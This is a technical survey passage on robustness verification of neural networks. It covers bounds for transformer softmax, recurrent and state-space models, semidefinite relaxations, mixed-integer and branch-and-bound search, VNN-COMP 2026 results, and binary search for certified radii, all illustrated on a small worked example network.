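The layer outputs a weighted average of the tokens' contents. Both the products and the softmax need relaxations of their own.

For a product xy with x and y between −1 and 1, the planes 1 − x + y and 1 + x − y are both valid upper bounds. At x = 1, y = −1 the first plane is exact and the second is too high by 4, and at x = −1, y = 1 the reverse holds. Taking the smaller plane at each point gives a tighter bound, but not a linear one. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the planes with a ReLU. The smaller of two planes P and Q equals P − relu(P − Q), so a verifier can apply its existing linear bounds for ReLU and optimise their slopes as alpha-CROWN does. The three researchers tested this on 10 text sentiment classifiers, with 140 verification tasks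 each, and got more precise results than the previous best method on most tasks.

In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) compute the exact minimum of any weighted sum of softmax outputs, given a range for each input score. At the minimum, every input score is at one end of its range. With 16 tokens there are 65,536 such combinations, but sorting the weights in the sum reduces the candidates to 17. They built this into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small attention networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The table shows the results with 16 tokens, where the margin is the correct class's score minus the other class's score.

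| ε | Share proved, CROWN | Share proved, exact softmax | Mean margin bound, CROWN | Mean margin bound, exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% | −8.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% | −74.5 | −2.1 |

Both methods are sound, so at ε = 0.05 the true minimum margin averages at least −2.1. CROWN's average bound of −74.5 is therefore at least 72 too low, which makes it almost uninformative about the network. The shares are of the images that the network classifies correctly, so certified accuracy as defined earlier would be somewhat lower.

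The improvement is smaller on harder tasks. With all ten digits and ε = 0.02, the share rises from 3.3% to 12.9%. Certified accuracy rises from 5.6% to 14.0% for networks with further nonlinear layers after the attention, tested on pictures of clothing at the same radius. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can do better if it uses only a separate range for each score. Any further gain has to come from using how the scores depend on each other, which is the kind of information IBP discards in the small example.

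*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) uses CROWN to certify edits that remove a skill from a transformer. Exact solvers that could measure the remaining error don't handle softmax, so for each claim the paper reports both the largest radius that CROWN proves and a radius at which an attack succeeds. The true radius lies between them. On a small ReLU network, CROWN's radius matched the exact one, but that does not show how tight the radius is on the transformer.

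### Recurrent networks and state-space models

A recurrent network carries a state from each time step to the next, so errors in the bounds accumulate. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, reduce these errors by cutting the range of an unstable unit at zero, which makes the ReLU relaxation exact on each side. Every cut doubles the number of cases, so they cut only at the time steps that contribute most to the property. On image and pen-stroke data, their method verified more inputs than the same kind of bounds did without cuts.

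Xie and Alanwar measured how IBP behaves over long texts, using small two-layer models that classify film reviews. The results depend on how a model updates its state. Mamba, a state-space model, multiplies each number in its state by a factor between 0 and 1, then adds a new term. Multiplying a range by a positive factor doesn't mix it with other ranges, so the recurrence adds no error beyond the error from computing the factors and new terms at each step.

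The bounds can still be very loose. Xie and Alanwar divided the margin lost under IBP by the margin loss that the network's actual slopes imply for a small change in the input. For Mamba and similar models, this ratio was between 508 and 178,000 after ordinary training, and it barely changed between 256 and 4,096 tokens of added text. Training with interval bounds reduced it to about 2. In models whose state rotates, the ratio was about 5 × 10^65 even without added text. Storing the state's range as discs instead of boxes reduced it to about 5,000 to 6,000 on the same networks.

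IBP works poorly on LSTMs and GRUs, two older recurrent designs. Xie and Alanwar let a single token vary and measured how the radius they could prove changed with the token's distance from the end of the text. With IBP, the median radius fell to about a ten-thousandth of its nearest-token value within 16 steps, and IBP proved nothing from 128 steps on. At 64 steps, CROWN still proved at least a tenth of the nearest-token radius on every document tested, but each bound took 160 to 181 seconds. CROWN-IBP proved nothing at that distance because the intervals it uses for the hidden units were already too wide.

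## Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming and exact search

CROWN gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the example network's output and alpha-CROWN does no better, so the network remains unverified although its true maximum is −0.5. Two general methods can tighten the bound. Semidefinite programming uses a relaxation that accounts for how the hidden units vary together, and exact search splits the problem into cases until simple bounds are tight enough. Both take more computation than CROWN, and the better choice depends mostly on the shape of the input region and the number of inputs.

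### The ReLU as quadratic constraints

Soletskyi and Dalrymple follow a method that Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues published in 2018. It starts from a description of the ReLU that needs no cases. If y is the sum that enters a unit, then z = relu(y) exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z(z − y) = 0

The equation leaves only z = 0 and z = y, and the inequalities force z to be the larger of the two. Quadratic constraints can also describe input regions. A ball of radius ε around the origin is the set where x1² + … + xd² ≤ ε², and a box is the set where every xi² ≤ ε².

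Because the constraints multiply unknowns together, maximising the output under them is as hard as the original problem. The method isolates the difficulty by putting all the values in one vector and tabulating their products. For the example network, let z1 = relu(x1 + x2) and z2 = relu(x1 − x2), and let

v = (1, x1, x2, z1, z2)

P = v vᵀ

P is a 5-by-5 matrix. Its first row contains the values themselves, and the other rows contain products such as x1·z2. Every constraint is linear in the entries of P. For instance, the ReLU equation for z1 requires the z1·z1 entry to equal the sum of the x1·z1 and x2·z1 entries. The output, z1 + z2 − 2.5, is also linear.

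The remaining difficulty is that P must be the product table of a single vector v. Such a matrix has rank 1 and is positive semidefinite, which means aᵀPa ≥ 0 for every vector a (for a product table, aᵀPa is the square of a·v). The relaxation drops the rank condition and keeps everything else. Maximising a linear function over positive semidefinite matrices under linear constraints is a semidefinite program (SDP), which solvers handle in polynomial time. The matrix of every real input still satisfies the remaining constraints, so dropping the rank condition cannot lower the maximum, and the result is a valid output bound.

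Without the rank condition, P can be an average of several product tables, and the constraints have to hold only on average, which makes the bound looser.

### The bound on the example network

Let s = z1 + z2 and t = z1 − z2. Adding the two ReLU equations gives z1² + z2² = z1(x1 + x2) + z2(x1 − x2), which rearranges to

(s − x1)² + (t − x2)² = x1² + x2²

On the square, the right-hand side is at most 2, so s − x1 is at most √2. Since x1 is at most 1,

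f = s − 2.5 ≤ 1 + √2 − 2.5 ≈ −0.086

This is below 0, so it proves the network safe. The argument also holds for the relaxed problem, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares.

The relaxation can't give a lower number here because it allows the average of two cases with x1 = 1. In the first, x2 = 1, z1 = 1.707 and z2 = 0.707. In the second, x2 = −1 and the values of z1 and z2 are swapped. Neither case is possible in the real network, where x2 = 1 gives z1 = 2 and z2 = 0. But z1(z1 − x1 − x2) is −0.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the ReLU equation holds on average, and s is 1 + √2 in both.

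Within L∞ distance ε of the origin, the same argument gives a bound of (1 + √2)ε − 2.5. The critical radius is therefore about 1.04, compared with 0.83 for CROWN and a true value of 1.25. On a disc of radius 1, the bound is exact because x1² + x2² is at most 1, so s is at most 2 and f is at most −0.5.

### The dual problem

Numerical solvers stop slightly short of the exact answer. A matrix P that nearly maximises the output proves nothing, because a better one may exist. The dual problem removes this difficulty. Soletskyi and Dalrymple write the semidefinite program as

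maximise ⟨C, P⟩ + c, subject to A(P) = a and P positive semidefinite

where ⟨C, P⟩ multiplies the matching entries of two matrices and adds the results, and A(P) = a lists the linear constraints. The dual has one multiplier per constraint, collected in a vector λ:

minimise a·λ + c, subject to Aᵀ(λ) − C positive semidefinite

Any λ that meets the dual's condition gives a valid bound, even if another λ would give a tighter one. The inner product ⟨·, ·⟩ of two positive semidefinite matrices is never negative, so ⟨C, P⟩ ≤ ⟨Aᵀ(λ), P⟩ = λ·A(P) = a·λ for every allowed P.

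In the example, the multipliers come down to the choice of one positive number k. Because (s − x1 − k)² ≥ 0,

s − x1 ≤ k/2 + (s − x1)²/(2k) ≤ k/2 + 1/k

The best choice is k = √2, but k = 1.5 gives f ≤ −0.083, and any k from 1 to 2 proves that f ≤ 0. A solver can therefore stop early and still return a proof. Checking the proof only requires testing whether one matrix is positive semidefinite, with some allowance for rounding. Soletskyi and Dalrymple also rely on this property when they train networks against the bound.

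### How the bounds grow with the number of inputs

Soletskyi and Dalrymple prove two theorems about networks with random weights, in the limit where the number of inputs d and the number of units per layer h grow in proportion. For any fixed number of hidden layers, the semidefinite bound is of order 1 + ε on a ball of radius ε, however many inputs there are, and of order ε√d on a box. Linear programming and alpha-CROWN give looser bounds, which grow at least in proportion to εd even with one hidden layer and no biases.

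The proof for the semidefinite bound uses the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Ignoring the biases, the semidefinite bound is at most the product of these norms and the length of the longest input. The spectral norm of a random matrix levels off as the matrix grows. A box contains inputs of length ε√d, which explains the extra factor of √d.

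Linear bounds fail because of the constant terms in the upper lines. At x = 0, a network without biases outputs 0, but each unstable unit's upper line is above 0 there, and these excesses add up. With 100 inputs, 300 hidden units and ε = 1, the limiting formulas give at most about 0.91 for the semidefinite bound on the ball and at least about 10.8 for the alpha-CROWN bound.

For balls, this comparison understates how well alpha-CROWN can do, because the proof encloses the ball in a box before computing the range of each hidden unit. A verifier can instead compute those ranges from the ball itself, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The lower limit then falls from 10.8 to about 1.25 and grows as ε√d. The semidefinite bound is still better, since it doesn't grow with d, but the difference at realistic sizes is much smaller than the theorem suggests.

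In their experiments on balls and boxes with ε = 1, the alpha-CROWN gap was about ten times the semidefinite gap in almost every case, for both random and trained networks. They also tested whether several verifiers that split into cases, including alpha-beta-CROWN, could match the semidefinite bound on random networks over a box. All of them began to have difficulty at 10 to 20 inputs and hidden units per layer.

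The table shows how long each method took to verify networks with two hidden layers over a ball of radius 1.

| Inputs | Hidden units | Semidefinite, seconds | alpha-beta-CROWN, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 42 | 0.6 | 14.3 |
| 9 | 54 | 2.4 | 508 |
| 10 | 60 | 2.4 | 7,484 |
| 20 | 120 | 10.4 | timed out |
| 40 | 240 | 163 | timed out |

The semidefinite programming times are consistent with cubic growth in the size of the matrix P. P has 71 rows for 10 inputs and 281 for 40, so cubic growth would increase the time by a factor of 62, close to the measured factor of 68. For alpha-beta-CROWN, going from 9 to 10 inputs multiplied the time by almost 15.

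These conditions favour the semidefinite method, though. Soletskyi and Dalrymple had trained the networks to have a semidefinite bound of at most 0, so that method was certain to succeed. They also ran everything on a single Apple M2 Pro chip, whereas alpha-beta-CROWN gets much of its speed from large graphics processors. Better hardware would shorten the times in the last column but not change how steeply they grow.

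### Mixed-integer programming and SMT solving

The oldest exact methods give the problem to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming (MIP) adds a switch δ to each unstable unit, which has to be 0 or 1. If the unit's input y lies between l and u, the constraints are

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ y − l(1 − δ)

The constraints force z = y when δ = 1 and z = 0 when δ = 0. Everything else is linear, so a solver such as Gurobi can find the true maximum. The solver first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1. This reduces the constraints to the same upper line that CROWN uses, so the first bound on the example is again 0.5. The solver then improves the bound by fixing δ variables at 0 or 1, one after another. Narrower ranges for y give a better starting point, so alpha-beta-CROWN computes them with alpha-CROWN before it passes a small network to a MIP solver.

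An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for an input that breaks the property by combining a logical search over the units' states with arithmetic. In the example, such an input would give f > 0. If z1's unit is inactive, f is at most −0.5, so the solver records that this unit is active in any counterexample. The same reasoning applies to z2's unit. If both units are active, f is again at most −0.5, so no counterexample exists. Reluplex was a solver of this type, and NeuralSAT still records contradictions this way to reduce its later search.

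Both methods become slow on large networks. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to their limited use of graphics processors.

### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers do the splitting themselves and compute a fast bound for every case. They split further only where that bound is inconclusive. On the example network, with CROWN as the fast bound, the search goes as follows:

- On the whole square, f ≤ 0.5, which is inconclusive, so the verifier splits on z1's unit.
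- If that unit is inactive, f ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 − 2.5 ≤ −0.5. This case is finished.
- If it is active, z1 is exactly x1 + x2, and f ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1.5 ≤ 0.5. The verifier splits again, on z2's unit.
- If z2's unit is inactive, f = x1 + x2 − 2.5 ≤ −0.5.
- If both units are active, f = 2·x1 − 2.5 ≤ −0.5.

The search ends with three cases, each with a maximum of −0.5, so it proves safety and finds the true maximum. It doesn't have to treat "both inactive" separately, because the bound for the first finished case holds whether z2's unit is active or inactive.

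A verifier can also cut the input region into smaller boxes. The simplest rule that Li and colleagues describe halves the longest side of the box, but they usually prefer to weight each side's length by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound. CROWN's bound on the example is x1 − 0.5, which doesn't depend on x2, so the weighted rule cuts x1. The half with x1 below 0 gets a bound of −1.17. The other half gets 0.17, and cutting it again at x1 = 0.5 gives −0.7 and −0.1, so three boxes are enough to prove safety. This method works well with few inputs but badly with many, since halving each of 40 inputs once would produce about a trillion boxes.

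Splitting on a unit adds information that plain CROWN does not use. When both units are active, x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, but CROWN still bounds f over the whole square. This does no harm to the upper bound in the example, but the lower bound is 2·x1 − 2.5 ≥ −4.5, although f never falls below −2.5. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) brings the split constraints into the bound through multipliers:

f ≥ 2·x1 − 2.5 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2)

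This is valid for any β1 and β2 of at least 0, since it only subtracts nonnegative numbers. With both set to 1, the x terms cancel and the bound becomes −2.5, the true minimum. Gradient steps can tune the multipliers together with alpha-CROWN's slopes, so the verifier needs no linear-programming solver and can process many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. If the verifier stops early, the worst bound across all cases, finished or not, is still valid for the whole region.

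Cutting planes reduce the number of splits. They are linear inequalities that every real input satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. The cuts z1 ≤ 1 + x2 and z2 ≤ 1 − x2 from the previous section prove the network safe without any splitting. A 2022 extension called GCP-CROWN takes such cuts from a MIP solver and adds them to the bound through further multipliers. BICCOS, from 2024, also derives cuts from cases the search has already settled. For instance, once the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists with z1's unit inactive, it can require δ1 = 1 in all remaining cases.

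The order of the search matters mainly when the property is false, because a proof has to cover every case anyway. The method in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) first visits the cases most likely to contain a counterexample, based on how often the verifier has already split a case and how far its bound is from the threshold. On 690 problems, it was up to 80 times faster than existing methods, with most of the speedup on properties that turned out to be false.

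### Balls and larger networks

A full semidefinite program is too slow for most practical networks. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the best solvers and hardware cannot handle more than about 10,000 units. Its own method keeps part of the semidefinite program's advantage on ball-shaped input sets and needs roughly as much computation as alpha-CROWN.

The example network on a disc of radius 1 shows how. The sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each range from −√2 to √2, but they cannot both be at their limits, because together they fill a disc of radius √2. CROWN uses only the separate ranges, as if the two sums filled a square, and gets

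f ≤ x1 + √2 − 2.5 ≤ −0.086

The match with the semidefinite bound on the square is a coincidence. SDP-CROWN keeps the same slope but uses a semidefinite argument to find the smallest constant valid on the disc. The constant falls from √2 to 1, which gives f ≤ x1 − 1.5 ≤ −0.5, and −0.5 is the true maximum. With n units, the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n. The method adds only one parameter per layer.

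Chiu and colleagues tested it on 200 images per network, with inputs restricted to L2 balls. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for three of their nine networks, along with the upper bound on it obtained from attacks.

| Method | Small fully connected, digits | Small convolutional, digits | Large convolutional, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack ceiling | 54 | 84.5 | 72.5 |
| Full semidefinite | 53 | too slow | too slow |
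| SDP-CROWN | 32.5 | 81.5 | 63.5 |
| GCP-CROWN | 41 | 19.5 | 6 |
| beta-CROWN | 36 | 16 | 5 |
| alpha-CROWN | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Product of spectral norms | 29 | 77.5 | 47.5 |

On the large network, which has about 65,000 units, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image and beta-CROWN took 289. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms took about a second in total and certified 47.5% of the images, far more than any branching method did.

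Part of this comes from the networks, which Chiu and colleagues retrained to have a small product of spectral norms. The retraining directly helps that method and probably helps SDP-CROWN too. On the small fully connected network, GCP-CROWN also beat SDP-CROWN, but it took 173 seconds per image compared with 2.5 for SDP-CROWN. The full semidefinite program came within one percentage point of the attack ceiling on that network, but took about 18 minutes per image.

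### Where verifiers stand in 2026

The annual verification competition is the best evidence of what exact search can do on boxes. Every team used CPUs in 2020, but by 2022 the top three used GPUs and branch and bound, as Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) describe in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*. Ladner and colleagues report that the same combination, with linear bounds, led again in 2026. None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions semidefinite programming.

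The main track in 2026 had 3,373 queries about 467 networks, which ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds to about 20 minutes per query. alpha-beta-CROWN won by settling 3,164 queries (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 (92%). PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 79% and 78%.

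The overall share slightly overstates the leaders' performance. Almost a third of the queries come from one benchmark, safeNLP, which uses networks with about 4,000 parameters to classify sentences. Both leaders settled every safeNLP query. Without that benchmark, alpha-beta-CROWN's share is 91%. Teams also choose the settings for each tool, so a verifier run with default settings on a new network may perform worse.

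One entrant, SuperSimple, shows how much the splitting adds, because it runs an attack, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, without any splitting. It settled 46% of the queries, finding 1,007 counterexamples, not many fewer than the winner, but only 544 proofs. This somewhat understates how well simple bounds work, since several benchmarks excluded the queries that CROWN could already prove.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Queries | Settled by alpha-beta-CROWN | Settled by SuperSimple |
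|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% | 50% |
| Image generators | 5 | 500,000–68 million | 21 | 95% | none |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% | 16.5% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | none |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 100% | none |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, the largest network in the competition with 138 million parameters, but some of those properties let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are far smaller and much harder to verify. The controller certificates have to hold over the whole range of states, which is a very large region, but there are at most six inputs, so the verifier can split it into small enough pieces.

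On the transformer benchmark, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the winner reported 123. This may be a real advance, but a false proof would probably have gone unpenalized, because the benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly all images with known counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 queries, but PyRAT settled 78% and SuperSimple 43%. The same verifier can therefore give different verdicts on two networks with identical outputs, which matters when comparing networks by their bounds.

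### Which method to use

Li and colleagues recommend starting with an attack, then trying a single pass of linear bounds, and splitting only if both are inconclusive. This order makes sense for almost any network because the first two steps are fast and often give a conclusive result.

For small boxes around data points, the standard choice is alpha-CROWN followed by branch and bound on the units. This method scales to millions of parameters if the radius is small enough that few units are unstable.

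Splitting the input region works for controllers with up to about six inputs, even when the region is the full operating range. Input splitting in alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes, but an engineer can enclose a region of another shape in a box and verify the statement "x is outside the region, or f(x) ≤ 0", as Li and colleagues do for control problems.

Semidefinite methods work best when the input region is a ball in ten or more dimensions. The full semidefinite program is practical for networks with a few hundred units, and SDP-CROWN is the better choice for larger ones. The product of spectral norms is quick to compute, so it makes sense to start with it, particularly if training has kept the weights small.

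MIP or a completed branch-and-bound search can find the true maximum on small networks, for example to measure how loose a faster bound is.

No good method exists yet for large boxes with many inputs. Linear bounds are too loose, splitting produces too many cases, and even the semidefinite bound grows with √d. Ordinary training can also make verification harder. Soletskyi and Dalrymple found that when their classifiers became perfect and safe without special training, the weights were too large for alpha-CROWN or the semidefinite bound to prove it.

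## Finding the tightest threshold that can be proved

Some verifiers return an output bound directly. IBP, CROWN and semidefinite programming each compute a bound B for a given input region, and a mixed-integer solver that runs to completion finds the true maximum. Other verifiers only return yes or no. An SMT solver, for example, looks for an input with f(x) > c, and the user has to choose c in advance. A branch-and-bound verifier usually drops a case as soon as the bound for that case is at or below c, so its final bound may be barely lower than c. The user has to run such a verifier repeatedly with different values of c to find the smallest one for which it can prove f(x) ≤ c.

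Finding a critical radius usually requires running either kind of verifier repeatedly, because each new radius defines a new input region that needs new bounds.

### Binary search

A proof for one region also covers every smaller region inside it, and a counterexample in one region also lies in every larger region around it. Binary search uses this to find a critical radius:

1. Choose a radius lo that the verifier can prove and a larger radius hi that it cannot.
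2. Run the verifier at the midpoint, (lo + hi)/2.
3. If it returns a proof, set lo to the midpoint. If not, set hi to the midpoint.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until hi − lo is at most a tolerance δ, then record lo.

Only lo comes with a proof, so the search shouldn't record a value between lo and hi. Each query halves the range. From the starting values of lo and hi, the number of queries is therefore

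log2((hi − lo)/δ), rounded up

A range from 0 to 2 with a tolerance of 0.01 takes eight queries.

If no upper end is known, the search must first find one. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) doubles the radius until the proof fails, then repeatedly halves the range. With a starting radius of 0.01 and a threshold of 1.25, this takes eight queries to reach 1.28 and six more to narrow the range to 0.01. That is 14 queries instead of eight, but half of them use radii of 0.64 or less, where proofs tend to be quick. For transformers, Liu and colleagues also raise the upper end from 0.01 until the proof fails, but then halve the range a fixed number of times, so the precision of their result depends on how wide the range was when the halving began.

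The same search finds the smallest provable output threshold for a fixed region. For the example network on its original square, the attack value of −0.5 and the CROWN bound of 0.5 give a starting range of width 1, so seven queries are enough for a tolerance of 0.01. A complete verifier proves all seven, giving a threshold of −0.492. Trying the attack value plus the tolerance first, here −0.49, may be faster, because that one query finishes the search if the attack came close enough to the true maximum.

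### One network, four thresholds

Suppose both inputs of the example network can range from −r to r. The network is safe if its output is at most 0, and the question is how large r can be. The table shows each method's exact threshold and the interval that remains after eight queries, starting from [0, 2].

| Method | Exact threshold | Largest r proved | Smallest r not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 1.25 | 1.250 | 1.258 |
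| Semidefinite bound | 1.036 | 1.031 | 1.039 |
| CROWN | 0.833 | 0.828 | 0.836 |
| IBP | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.633 |

With CROWN, for example, the bound is 3r − 2.5. The first query, at r = 1, gives 0.5 and fails. The second, at 0.5, gives −1 and succeeds. The third, at 0.75, also succeeds, and the remaining five narrow the range around 0.833.

The network is the same in every row, so the proved threshold depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network. The same branch-and-bound verifier proves safety up to 0.833 when it has time for only one CROWN pass, and up to 1.25 when it has time for two splits. A record of the threshold should therefore include the verifier, its settings, the time limit and the hardware.

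The last column also means different things in different rows. Exact search finds a real counterexample at 1.258. At 0.836, CROWN fails to find a proof, although the network is safe there. For an incomplete verifier, binary search brackets the largest radius the verifier can prove safe, and the network's true critical radius may lie well above that range.

### Time-outs and two-sided results

A complete verifier with a time limit has the same problem. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that it then behaves like an incomplete verifier and settles only some queries. Binary search makes this worse because it moves towards the hardest queries. In the example, a single CROWN pass is enough below 0.833, and the verifier can stop at the first counterexample above 1.25, but it has to split between these values.

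In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for the critical radius, where proofs give way to counterexamples, for ten images of handwritten digits on three small networks. They limited each query to one hour. Of 798 queries, 474 timed out, many of them near the critical radius, and only 36 ended in a counterexample. Their solver, SYMPHONY, is a general-purpose program that doesn't run an attack first, which may explain why most of the queries that should have ended in a counterexample timed out.

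If the search treats a time-out as a failed proof and continues, the recorded radius is still valid, but the result looks more precise than it is. Suppose an exact verifier times out on the example network whenever r is between 1.2 and 1.3. Binary search would converge to 1.2 and return a range less than 0.01 wide, although nobody has found a counterexample below 1.3.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses a search in which a proof raises the lower end of the range, a counterexample lowers the upper end, and a time-out changes neither. After a time-out at the midpoint, the search tries a quarter of the way up from the lower end, then a quarter of the way down from the upper end, then an eighth from each end, and so on. It stops when the range is narrow enough or the total time runs out, and returns both ends. In the example,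 it would approach 1.2 from below and 1.3 from above, so the result should be reported as "proved up to 1.2, refuted from 1.3".

The upper end is much easier to improve than the lower one, because running the network on a counterexample is enough to confirm it. When Elsaleh and colleagues find a counterexample, they set the upper end to its distance from the original input, which may be smaller than the radius they queried. Moving the counterexample towards the original input until the network's answer changes often lowers the upper end further. In the example, an attack at r = 1.5 might return the point (1.5, 0), where the output is 0.5. The output stays positive as this point moves towards the origin until x1 = 1.25, so the upper end drops to the true critical radius without another call to the verifier.

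An attack can also supply the upper end of the range when the verifier is incomplete. With CROWN, the range in the example would run from 0.828 to just above 1.25.

### Reusing work between queries

Successive queries in a search differ only in their radius, so a verifier can reuse some of its earlier work. Elsaleh and colleagues store combinations of active and inactive units that the verifier has ruled out. If no counterexample with z1's unit inactive exists at r = 1.25, none exists at r = 1.1 either, because the larger square contains the smaller one. The same conclusion would be wrong at r = 1.3, so their method reuses stored combinations only when going from a larger region to a smaller one.

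The test used 1,000 images of digits, a network with two hidden layers, and a tolerance of 0.001. Average time per image fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the search finished for 185 images, up from 160. More than 80% of the images still had no radius at the requested precision.

Bosman, Liu and colleagues reuse the solver's search tree and cutting planes instead. On one network, starting from an earlier proof cut the average time for another proof from 538 seconds to 16, but starting from an earlier counterexample raised the average time to find another from 142 seconds to 731. They report that reuse solved 300 of the 474 queries that had timed out, although their breakdown by query type adds up to only 255.

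They also reused work from one network on another, which would be useful for comparing checkpoints. The average time fell from 978 to 350 seconds, mostly because some queries no longer timed out, but 43 of the 133 queries became slower. Successive checkpoints from one training run are probably more alike than these networks were, but the experiment didn't include any.

Binary search can also speed up a single query. Along one path of a branch-and-bound tree, the bound usually improves with each split. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), Ren, Zhang and colleagues therefore make several splits at once and search backwards for the first point where the bound is good enough. This reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems.

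### Optimising directly

An alternative to a series of yes-or-no queries is to make the threshold itself the quantity that the solver optimises. Tjeng and colleagues built a mixed-integer verifier, MIPVerify, that can find the nearest misclassified input by solving

minimise distance(x′, x), subject to the network misclassifying x′

If an output of at least 0 counts as a misclassification, the solution for the example network is x′ = (1.25, 0), so one run gives the critical radius of 1.25. If the solver stops early, it still gives a lower bound on the critical radius, and often a counterexample whose distance is an upper bound.

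MIPVerify found these distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Part of the speed comes from computing narrow ranges for the hidden units, with interval arithmetic first and linear programming only where a better range could help. Computing the ranges over only the allowed perturbations, instead of all possible images, also saves time. On a digit classifier with a fixed radius of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues cut the average time per image from 58 seconds to 3.5 seconds this way. The saving favours binary search, because every query has a fixed radius. An optimiser that minimises the distance directly needs an assumed maximum radius to get the same benefit.

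*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn existing yes-or-no verifiers into optimisers. Its program, MarabouOpt, extends the Reluplex-based verifier Marabou to find either the largest output in a fixed region or the smallest change to an input that causes a failure. It searches through combinations of active and inactive units. On the example network's original square, such a search might first consider the case where both units are active and find the output −0.5. If the bounds for the remaining cases are no higher than −0.5, it can discard them and return −0.5 as the maximum. Binary search would go through the same cases again for each new threshold.

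MarabouOpt was faster than binary search with an ordinary verifier, and it did better than MIPVerify on some benchmarks and worse on others. Binary search is still common because it works with any verifier, so a researcher can switch verifiers when the network changes.

### The lowest confidence with a guarantee

The threshold can also be a confidence level. The fairness property in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* covers pairs of inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity. If the network classifies one input with confidence above κ, it must give the other the same class. Raising κ exempts more inputs and makes the property easier to satisfy, so binary search can look for the lowest κ at which the property holds.

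These networks consist of logic gates with two inputs each, such as NAND and XOR. Each class has its own block of output gates, and the confidence is the winning class's share of all the output gates that output 1. Because every value is 0 or 1, a solver for Boolean formulas can verify the network directly. With two classes, the winner's share is always between 0.5 and 1, so four queries are enough to search that range with a tolerance of 0.05.

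The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and classified people from tabular data such as credit records. The search finished within the eight-hour limit for every network except the German credit models with more than 100 gates per layer. The queries also took longer here as κ approached the boundary. For each fairness threshold, the researchers confirmed that at least one input reaches that confidence, so none of these guarantees holds merely because no input qualifies.

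### Critical radii across a set of images

A critical radius describes one input. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured how the radii vary across many images, using 12 fully connected networks that other researchers had trained on handwritten digits. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and left out any that the network misclassified, which gave 2,301 pairs of a network and an image. They tested radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002 and limited each query to one hour of processor time.

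To avoid waiting for slow queries, they used k-binary search, which runs k queries in parallel. With k = 2, the search divides the range into three equal parts and queries both dividing points. If the verifier proves the larger radius first, the search can cancel the query at the smaller radius, because the proof covers that radius too. A counterexample at the smaller radius makes the query at the larger one unnecessary. The table shows averages per training image.

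| Queries in parallel | Number of queries | Processor time, seconds | Elapsed time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 10,162 | 9,781 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 12,750 | 6,717 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 19,582 | 5,574 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 27,234 | 4,433 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 15,657 | 5,878 |

Running two queries in parallel (k = 2) reduced the elapsed time by about a third but used a quarter more processor time. The comparison is imperfect because 39% of the queries in the one-at-a-time search ran out of memory, against 1% with k = 2. All five settings found the same radii. The main measurements used k = 2, and time-outs or errors left a gap around the critical radius in only 61 of the 2,301 cases. These measurements took about 8,100 hours of processor time, an average of 3.5 hours per case.

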